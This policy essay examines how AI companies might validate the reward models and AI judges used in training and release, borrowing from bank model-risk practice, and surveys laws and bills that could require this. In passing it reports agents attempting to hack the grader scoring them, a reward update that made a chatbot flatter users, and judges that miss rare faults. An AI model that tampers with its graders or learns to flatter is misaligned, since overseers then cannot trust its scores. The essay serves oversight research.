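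Risk.net's comment article *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that many banks avoided the question by classifying Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a productivity tool instead of a model. An AI head at a large global bank told the publication, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, accepts that such models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but wants banks to validate the applications built on them before use. Sharma says testing supports this recommendation but has kept the results confidential. Sharma's position seems better for graders, because a validator can test how well a language model applies one rubric to one kind of answer, even though nobody can test everything the model might do.

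An AI company shouldn't assume that banks have a finished procedure for validating AI systems that it can borrow. In ProSight's survey, conducted before the April guidance, 59% of institutions kept AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14% a year earlier. When asked about the systems in that inventory, 42% said they never validated them. McKinsey reports that 18% of the European banks it surveyed had developed validation standards for generative AI, and 4% had built dedicated tools.

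The most complete bank framework is *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by a team at Wells Fargo and representing their views, not necessarily the bank's. It lists six checks on a system's design and five on its outputs. For example, validators compare the system with a simpler method to see whether its complexity is worth it. They also replace words with synonyms or add misspellings to see whether the output changes, and group similar inputs to find the kinds the system handles badly. Because people can't read every output, the team accepts AI judges and other automatic measures, but wants people to review a sample each time to measure how large the errors are. The paper doesn't report how well any judge agreed with human reviewers.

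Breeden's 2025 framework, presented at a credit conference in Edinburgh, has an AI judge monitor a bank's customer-service system. Breeden thinks a vague question, such as whether a message is ethical, can lead the judge to repeat the system's own biases, and so recommends that staff write a list of specific statements that must be true of any acceptable message. The judge checks each sampled message against the list and passes doubtful ones to a person. Breeden also wants a fallback already running on a small share of the work, because managers are reluctant to switch off a faulty system without a replacement. This looks practical, but Breeden gives no figures for how often the judge agrees with human reviewers.

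*Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes uses of generative AI and, despite its title, explicitly does not propose a framework for risk control.

Researchers have measured AI judges on financial tasks. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, the DeepSeek judge agreed with the human labels on 91.4% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.83, although all the labels came from a single researcher. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) studied how language models judge assessments of the risk posed by different kinds of merchant. It compared the judges with one another, with ratings from 26 payment-industry experts, and with actual results from a payment network. The last comparison is the closest match to what banks do with credit scores, because it uses real outcomes. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) had four AI judges score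 the same financial work and left comparison with people for later. The average correlation between the judges' scores was only 0.43 to 0.54, depending on which quality of the work they were scoring.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends that financial companies calibrate AI judges against examples rated by people and have experts recheck them periodically. Banks seem similarly cautious. Almost a third have partly automated their testing of generative AI, according to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, but few let an AI judge approve a system by itself.

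### Letting AI do the validating

An AI company would want to use its own agents to validate its graders. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) explains in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* how easily a company could overestimate the benefit. If a bank replaces a slow manual review with organised records, automatic tests and an AI agent, and then finds more faults, the improvement may come entirely from the records and tests.

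The proposed remedy is to build the automatic workflow without a language model first, then add one agent task and count only the faults it finds that the workflow missed. To try out this scoring method, Ahmadi Achachlouei created six versions of an artificial credit scorecard with five faults among them. Automatic tests reported three of the faults. In one of the other two, a group of borrowers had 45 defaults against an expected 20, and the developer's note described this as acceptable. In the other, a study of the model's inputs lacked the evidence needed to check the model's effect on different groups of people.

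Five simple scripts then stood in for agents. One of them only repeated the results of the automatic tests. It received credit for three of the five faults under ordinary scoring and none under the stricter method. After Ahmadi Achachlouei added an automatic check for defaults in each group of borrowers, the script's ordinary score rose to four out of five, although the script was unchanged.

The study did not test a language model, so it provides no evidence yet that agents improve validation. It does show that a fair test of them is hard to build. Earlier versions of the test passed all their own checks but had nine defects in total, such as records whose wording hinted at the answer.

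It also shows how to calculate when an agent would pay for itself. With fixed costs of $100,000, running costs of $100 per validation and staff costs of $150 an hour, an agent used on 10 validations has to save 67 hours on each. That falls to 14 hours with 50 validations, and would be about three hours with the 300 graders in the invented run. An AI company therefore needs a much smaller saving per validation than most banks do, provided that the agent doesn't share the graders' blind spots.

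Evidence on ordinary automation is mixed. McKinsey says automation can reduce validation time by 30% to 50%. In Deloitte's survey, 26% of banks said it had made validation significantly more efficient, but 36% said it had made no difference to efficiency, and 48% saw no effect on accuracy. Both firms sell advice on the subject, but Deloitte's figures come from the banks.

### A rough budget

The main cost of validating a grader is paying people to label answers. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points, the number of pairs of answers is

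n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.03²

where p is the grader's accuracy. The worst case is an accuracy of 50%, which requires about 1,070 pairs. If accuracy is near 80%, about 680 are enough. A margin of 5 points would need only about 250.

Suppose the invented run lasts eight weeks. The company tests the 10 top-ranked graders to within 3 points, once before training and four times during it. It tests the 40 middle-ranked graders to within 5 points, once before training and once during it. Three labellers judge every pair, each verdict takes five minutes, and each labeller costs $60 an hour. A validator costs $150 an hour and spends 20 hours on each top-ranked test and 10 on each middle-ranked one. In the bottom group, all 250 graders get the automatic check for loopholes, and validators also spend two hours on each of 60 chosen at random.

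| Graders | Tests | Human verdicts | Labelling hours | Validators' hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 50 | 102,000 | 8,500 | 1,000 | $660,000 |
| Middle 40 | 80 | 60,000 | 5,000 | 800 | $420,000 |
| Bottom 250 | 60 reviews | 0 | 0 | 120 | $18,000 |
| Total | | 162,000 | 13,500 | 1,920 | $1,098,000 |

Anthropic has planned $1 billion for its work with Accenture, about 900 times the cost of this programme. Testing all 300 graders to the top standard would cost nearly $20 million and take 255,000 hours of labelling, so the ranking matters a great deal.

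Tests of this size are not unusual in research. *SciIntBench* (2026), which examines whether models follow research integrity norms, had three people label 1,000 answers to check its AI judges. That is 3,000 verdicts, compared with 2,040 in one of the top-ranked tests above.

Some of these assumptions could be badly wrong. If a medical verdict takes a doctor 15 minutes at $200 an hour, the labels for one top-ranked test cost $102,000 instead of $10,200. Costs could also be lower, because labels describe the answers and not the grader. Five judges that score the same kind of answer can share one set of labels, but only if their rubrics measure the same thing.

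The comparison with banks' staffing is fairly encouraging. Large banks in Deloitte's survey have 365 models on average, close to the 300 graders here, and 84% of them have fewer than 100 people dedicated to validation. *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) found a median of two model developers for every validator across 53 financial firms. The AI company would need about 1,900 hours of validators' time per run, roughly one person's working year, but much of it within a few weeks.

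Banks' practices suit an AI company least well on speed. Banks validate 39% of their models each year, according to Deloitte, which would be about 140 models at an average large bank. The invented company runs 130 tests in about ten weeks, although a full bank validation involves much more than an accuracy test. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, has claimed that applying the 2011 guidance to AI delayed approval of new or updated tools by up to nine months, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS. The institute was arguing for looser rules and cited the longest delay. Still, a company that waited nine months to approve a reward model could have completed four training runs of about ten weeks each.

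### What fits into a training schedule

The company can keep the inventory, log changes, rescore anchor answers and check unit tests for loopholes without delaying training. Most of this work is automatic once the tools are built. Repeat tests of the top-ranked graders need not delay training either. 100 labellers working six hours a day can label a full round for all ten graders in about three working days while training continues. The company would have to go back to an earlier copy of the policy only if a grader failed.

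The tests before training would delay it significantly. The same 100 people would need seven working days to label answers for the top and middle groups, and ten validators would need almost two weeks for their work. The company could do some of this while the previous run is finishing, but it can't test a new grader on a policy's answers until that policy exists. Specialist labels would take longer. Twenty doctors working two hours a day would need about 13 working days for a single top-ranked test. Clearing a backlog can be slower still, as Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training tasks suggests.

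An AI company could also borrow the American guidance's exception for urgent business needs and use a grader before testing is finished. It would give the grader a small share of the reward, keep the model being trained close to its starting point, and save copies of the model more often. This would be a sensible compromise for a rubric on legal writing but a poor one for a release judge, because people would be using the model before the judge had been fully tested.

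Rare faults are the hardest problem, because a judge can miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, the judge marked all 105 answers as faithful descriptions. It agreed with the researchers on 102 answers but missed all three unfaithful ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in a larger test, which asked language models to choose the better sentence in each pair from a grammar benchmark. A panel of three models agreed with human judges on about 95% of the pairs, but caught only about 11% of those where the humans rejected the benchmark's own answer.

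A company needs about 96 faulty answers to measure, even to within 10 percentage points, the share of faults that a judge catches. If 3% of answers are faulty, people have to label about 3,200 to find that many, which is expensive but possible. If the fault is a dangerous answer that appears once in 10,000 answers, they have to label about 960,000. The company can write faulty answers itself and see whether the judge catches them, as Ahmadi Achachlouei did with the scorecard. But there is no established way to estimate how many faults a judge would miss among the kinds that nobody thought to write.

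## Should these controls be required by law?

No law specifically requires an American AI company to run the tests described so far. The main AI statutes in the European Union, California and New York don't name reward models or AI judges, though some of their wording covers these graders indirectly. Congress is considering bills that might go further. A law that dealt with graders directly could require anything from keeping a description on file to getting a regulator's approval, and the case for such a law depends heavily on how much it requires.

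### What the law reaches now

The closest legal match to these controls is *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, which lists what a developer must document about a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots. The list includes the training process, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Reinforcement learning optimises a model for its graders' scores, so a full answer would have to describe the graders. This is an inference, since the annex doesn't mention graders. A company could instead write that it designed the model to be helpful and harmless, which describes the company's goal rather than what training rewards.

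Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the code does little to rule out the vaguer answer. The sample entry in its documentation form covers training on human preferences in one sentence.

Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also describe their evaluation criteria and metrics, how they identify limitations and, where applicable, their alignment and fine-tuning work. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) places these duties under Measure 10.1 of the code's safety chapter. An AI judge that scores a safety test is part of an evaluation method, so it should appear in these documents. But a company can describe a judge in detail without showing that it is accurate. Developers also hand over the documents only when the EU's AI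 Office or a national authority asks for them, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

A reward model would rarely count as a regulated model in its own right. The Act's definition covers only models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a reward model outputs only a number.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law counts reinforcement learning toward a model's total computing power but doesn't address what that training rewarded. It targets catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion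 in damage. A release like OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which flattered users, would fall far below that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, but it puts its new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office could borrow bank examiners who already understand model validation, although the Act doesn't require it to examine graders. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as transparency legislation and argues that it is time for binding rules.

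The document that most resembles the banks' lines of defence is a White House accord with no legal force, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team then checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. Monitoring alignment well during training requires looking at the rewards, so the accord covers graders by implication. But it creates no new requirements, and Trump said that AI companies should police themselves, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.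 Basu (2026) reads the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the news outlet Transformer, compares three main proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

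None of the three appears to name graders. The MONITOR Act would probably cover the AI judges that score tests before release. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act might also see the rewards used in training, depending on their access.

The summer 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act set up a confidential channel through which anyone could report an incident, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, points out that the bill did not protect employees from losing their jobs for using the channel. This gap would have mattered for graders because the employees working with a bad reward are usually the first to notice it.

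Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes two public policy professors who disagree about how likely a bill is to become law. Steven Cohen of Columbia expects the administration to veto anything Congress enacts, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

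In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive outlines his own version of such a bill (Amodei, 2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how far AI systems can improve themselves, and control of the industry's overall pace. According to Stanton's account, a company would have to assess the risks each time it started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and the government could block training as well as release. In June, Amodei had asked for tests of models and a power to stop or reverse their release. The November version comes closer to covering graders because it applies during the period when they are used, but it doesn't name them either.

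| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach graders? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | In force | By implication, in documents that authorities can request |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | By implication, as part of evaluation methods |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if a company's own framework mentions them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | As in California |
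| White House accord | Voluntary | By implication, through monitoring during training |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | Possibly, through evaluations |
| MONITOR Act | Pending | Probably, for judges used in tests before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Possibly, through evaluators inside companies |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposal | By implication, through risk assessment and evaluators' access |

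### Four degrees of obligation

The mildest useful law would require a company to tell a regulator, and perhaps the public, which graders it uses, what each one rewards, how it combines their scores, and which tests each has passed. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's filing would have shown a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and no release test for sycophancy. If the filing had been due before release and someone had read it, they could have asked whether the new reward would encourage the model to flatter users, since people enjoy flattery. Disclosure after release would have informed the public only about a week earlier than the explanation OpenAI published in early May.

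Disclosure would help more with faults that readers can see in the text, such as the failure of Scale AI's medical rubrics to penalise errors.

A stricter law would make the company validate its own graders and have a named executive sign a statement of the results. Congress imposed a similar rule on company accounts after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their companies' financial reports, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. For graders, the executive might certify that people who did not build the graders tested them on the policy's current answers, and that the statement lists every known fault and every warning the company overruled.

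An executive who had to record the expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update and sign the record might well have delayed the release. A signature requirement probably wouldn't have caught Google's misplaced penalty on written reasoning, because a sensible law would exempt small runs that don't contribute to a production model. A signature is also only as reliable as the review behind it. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the spreadsheet model in the London Whale case, so an executive could have signed for it in good faith.

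Outside validation helps when reviewers have become too used to their own company's alarms. Some of Anthropic's reviewers may have been in that position before April 2026, when the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments. An outsider who sampled 30 environments at random from all its training environments would have had about a 96% chance of picking at least one with a flaw. The outsider would still have had to recognise the flaw, but would have had less reason to explain it away.

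A bill by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would create a profession of such outsiders. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article in favour of the bill, private verifiers working to a government standard would monitor the most powerful models continuously. They would report at least twice a year to CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Two reports a year would be far too slow for a grader in an eight-week training run, so verifiers would have to catch its faults through continuous monitoring.

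The strictest option is approval before use, which EU supervisors already require for the models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. A regulator with this power could have stopped the GPT-4o update, but it might have seen no reason to, because it would have relied largely on OpenAI's test results, which generally looked good. Approval might have helped more before the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents tried to hack the grader evaluating them. A regulator who had to approve that evaluation could have asked whether the agents could reach the grader.

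Approval is also slow. Suppose a company changes its most important graders four times during an eight-week run and waits two weeks for each approval. If training stops each time, the run takes twice as long. And supervisors can approve bad models, as they did with many that the ECB later restricted.

### The case for requiring them

The usual economic argument for regulation is that companies have too little reason to prevent harm to others, and this argument is stronger for AI graders than for credit scores. A bad grader can shape every answer from a product with hundreds of millions of users, who bear much of the harm. A bad credit scorecard mostly loses the bank money, so the bank already has some reason to check it.

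Customers can't be relied on to correct the problem by switching products, because they never see the grader and some of its faults make the product more pleasant. A user may prefer a chatbot that has learned to flatter, or to sound certain when it is wrong, over an honest one.

A company also benefits when the AI judges it uses for release decisions are lenient, as banks benefited from low estimates of risk. Applying the studies of banks to AI companies is an inference, but even the German banks, which were supervised, tended to produce the low estimates that were profitable for them.

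Competition makes voluntary testing harder to sustain. In the earlier budget, validating the graders for one run cost about $1.1 million, which a leading company could easily afford, but the tests before training took almost two weeks. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling that delay "very substantial" when American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. A company that waits two weeks loses ground to rivals that don't, but it loses much less if they all have to wait. Amodei argues that self-regulation can't be a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

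The comparison with banks also supports requiring these controls by law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that supervisors sit inside banks only because the government requires it, and that such monitoring fails without the threat of large fines. Karpf expects voluntary evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. They would work beside Anthropic staff whose pay starts at around $400,000, and if they earned a fifth of that, they would eventually apply for jobs there. A law could address part of this problem by funding validators through an industry levy, much as national banks pay for the OCC.

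### Immature methods and box-ticking

Experts in this field are often the least confident about its methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of advanced AI, and warns that some new safety practices may undermine established ones. The Washington Examiner article supports mandatory verification but admits that nobody can yet say when a system has been tested enough to be called safe. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for regulation, finds that OpenAI specified how state laws would be overridden far more fully than it specified the measurements, thresholds and assessor bodies on which the rest of the scheme depends.

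None of these works is about graders, but the evidence on graders supports the objection. A reward model's accuracy on standard tests poorly predicts the quality of the policy it will train. If Congress had required a minimum score on RewardBench 2, companies would have spent money reaching it, and the policies they trained might have been no better.

A law can require testing without setting a pass mark. The 2011 guidance for banks took this approach, asking banks to validate their models but mostly letting them choose the tests. Requiring developers to report their results could also help the testing methods mature. The largest studies of how reward models affect training covered fewer than 20 reward models, while a regulator that collected results from every major developer would soon have data on hundreds.

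Some rules don't need mature statistics. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, each combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They don't discuss graders, but some simple checks on graders could already become firm rules, such as rejecting any code test that passes a program which does nothing, or ensuring that an agent can't alter the grader that scores it. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems that lack a scientific answer from those where people agree on the answer but don't carry it out. These rules mostly address the second kind of problem, where a legal duty is most likely to help.

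Touzet and colleagues also describe a possible long-term scheme. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would check the results against preset limits before certifying a system. Applying this scheme to graders today would be premature, because nobody knows what harm to expect from a given error rate in a reward model.

Even a good list of rules can discourage people from using their judgement. Amodei says Anthropic asked only for transparency in 2023 and 2024 because rules written before the risks were clear could have produced pointless compliance work while missing the real dangers. A standard form would have had no place for the GPT-4o testers' unease, and a team that had completed the form might have felt even safer ignoring it. A law could require companies to record such objections and answer them in writing, which would help a little,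 although people can learn to write empty answers.

### Secrets, gaming and cost

A public register of graders would help competitors, and it could make the graders worse because the next model might be trained on the tests used to grade it. Those are good reasons not to publish graders, but inspection would largely avoid both problems, because validators can work on the company's premises and publish only error rates. Under Amodei's principles, companies would likewise share the most sensitive information with evaluators or regulators rather than the public. A regulator that kept copies of every company's graders would attract hackers, so it would do better to leave the graders with the companies.

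Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. The $1.1 million programme is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets California's $500 million threshold, and 22% for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. Karpf goes further, arguing that Amodei wants the government to require of everyone what Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage.

A revenue threshold answers the point about cost, but it would exempt a small company that trains a capable open-weight model with a carelessly designed reward. That may be acceptable while the most capable models come from very rich companies. Karpf's objection is harder to answer, because the companies have most of the expertise and will inevitably influence any standard. It would help if people with no stake in the companies wrote the standard, and if it required results, such as a judge's error rate on a fresh sample,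 without prescribing one company's method.

In *Send them in*, Leicht raises the opposite worry, that heavy-handed oversight could destabilise the industry and weaken America's position abroad. Leicht would instead have the government strengthen outside evaluators and secure their access to the companies, which is close to the third of the four degrees above.

### Testing the finished model, or suing afterwards

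Perhaps the law should ignore graders altogether, since the public is affected by what a model does, not by how its developer scored it in training. A rule about behaviour would let companies use a crude grader if the result was good, and it would still apply if training methods changed. A rule about reward models could be out of date in two years. Amodei's June essay compared AI to aircraft, which regulators test before flight.

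Most large-scale tests of a finished model need a grader. If a law limits dangerous answers without setting rules for who counts them, companies will be able to meet the limit by choosing a lenient judge. The judges used in release tests therefore need validation even under a law that regulates only the model's behaviour.

Tests at the end of development also come too late to prevent failures that happen before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The aircraft comparison supports earlier checks too, because the Federal Aviation Administration inspects and approves manufacturers' quality systems in addition to testing aircraft.

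Liability is the other main alternative. The law would make companies pay for the harm their models cause and let them work out how to avoid it, instead of telling them how to test their graders. No agency would need to understand reward models, and the law would not have to be rewritten as methods improve. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has said that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for their products.

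Liability works best when someone suffers a large loss, knows the cause and can prove it. A grader that makes a chatbot slightly too agreeable may do a little harm to millions of people, few of whom would notice and almost none of whom would sue. Anyone who sued would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and the evidence would be in training logs that no law requires the company to keep. Liability would also fall short in a catastrophe, which could cost more than any company can pay.

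The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim may not need to find out which grader was at fault. The Act would do less for users who take a model's bad advice.

Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued, and agrees that liability alone is not enough. But fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason not to commission validation reports, because a report that a grader is faulty becomes evidence in a later lawsuit. This is a strong argument for requiring these reports by law.

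### Regulating the company

A law that regulated each grader separately would be hard to apply to a training run that uses 300 of them. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating the developer instead, with duties that depend on features of the company, such as its spending on AI research, rather than on the size of each model. Their argument isn't based on graders, but it applies well to them. Under a company-wide duty, the regulator would ask whether the developer has a complete inventory of its graders, ranks them sensibly and acts on failed tests. A company couldn't escape this duty by replacing a reward model with a prompted judge, as it could under the American banking guidance's definition of a model.

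Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), argues for bank-style supervision, in which officials have continuing access to private information and some discretion over how to respond. Discretion addresses the complaint about checklists, because a supervisor can take a tester's unease seriously even if no rule mentions it, but it also lets a supervisor be lenient for bad reasons. American bank examiners lost some of their discretion in August 2026, when two agencies raised the threshold for formal findings, so AI companies could expect similar shifts in supervision.

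The amount of outside checking could also vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They cover a company's safety and security claims in general. For graders, the lowest might mean an annual look at the inventory and a sample of tests, and the highest would give auditors a live view of rewards during training.

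On the present evidence, a law could reasonably start by requiring confidential disclosure and a signed internal validation from the largest developers. Both are cheap, and neither depends on a particular statistical method. Outside validation is worth requiring for graders used to decide whether to release a model or to train models to act in the world, if enough qualified people can be found. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people, so a law that required outside validation of every grader next year would mostly lead to approvals without proper review.

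Requiring a regulator's approval before use makes sense only for the few judges used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The regulator could make approval fairly quick by testing the company's judge on a collection of dangerous answers that the company has never seen. About 100 answers would be enough to estimate roughly what share the judge catches. The regulator would have to run the test on machines it controls and replace the answers regularly, since a company that learned what they were could train its judge to recognise them.
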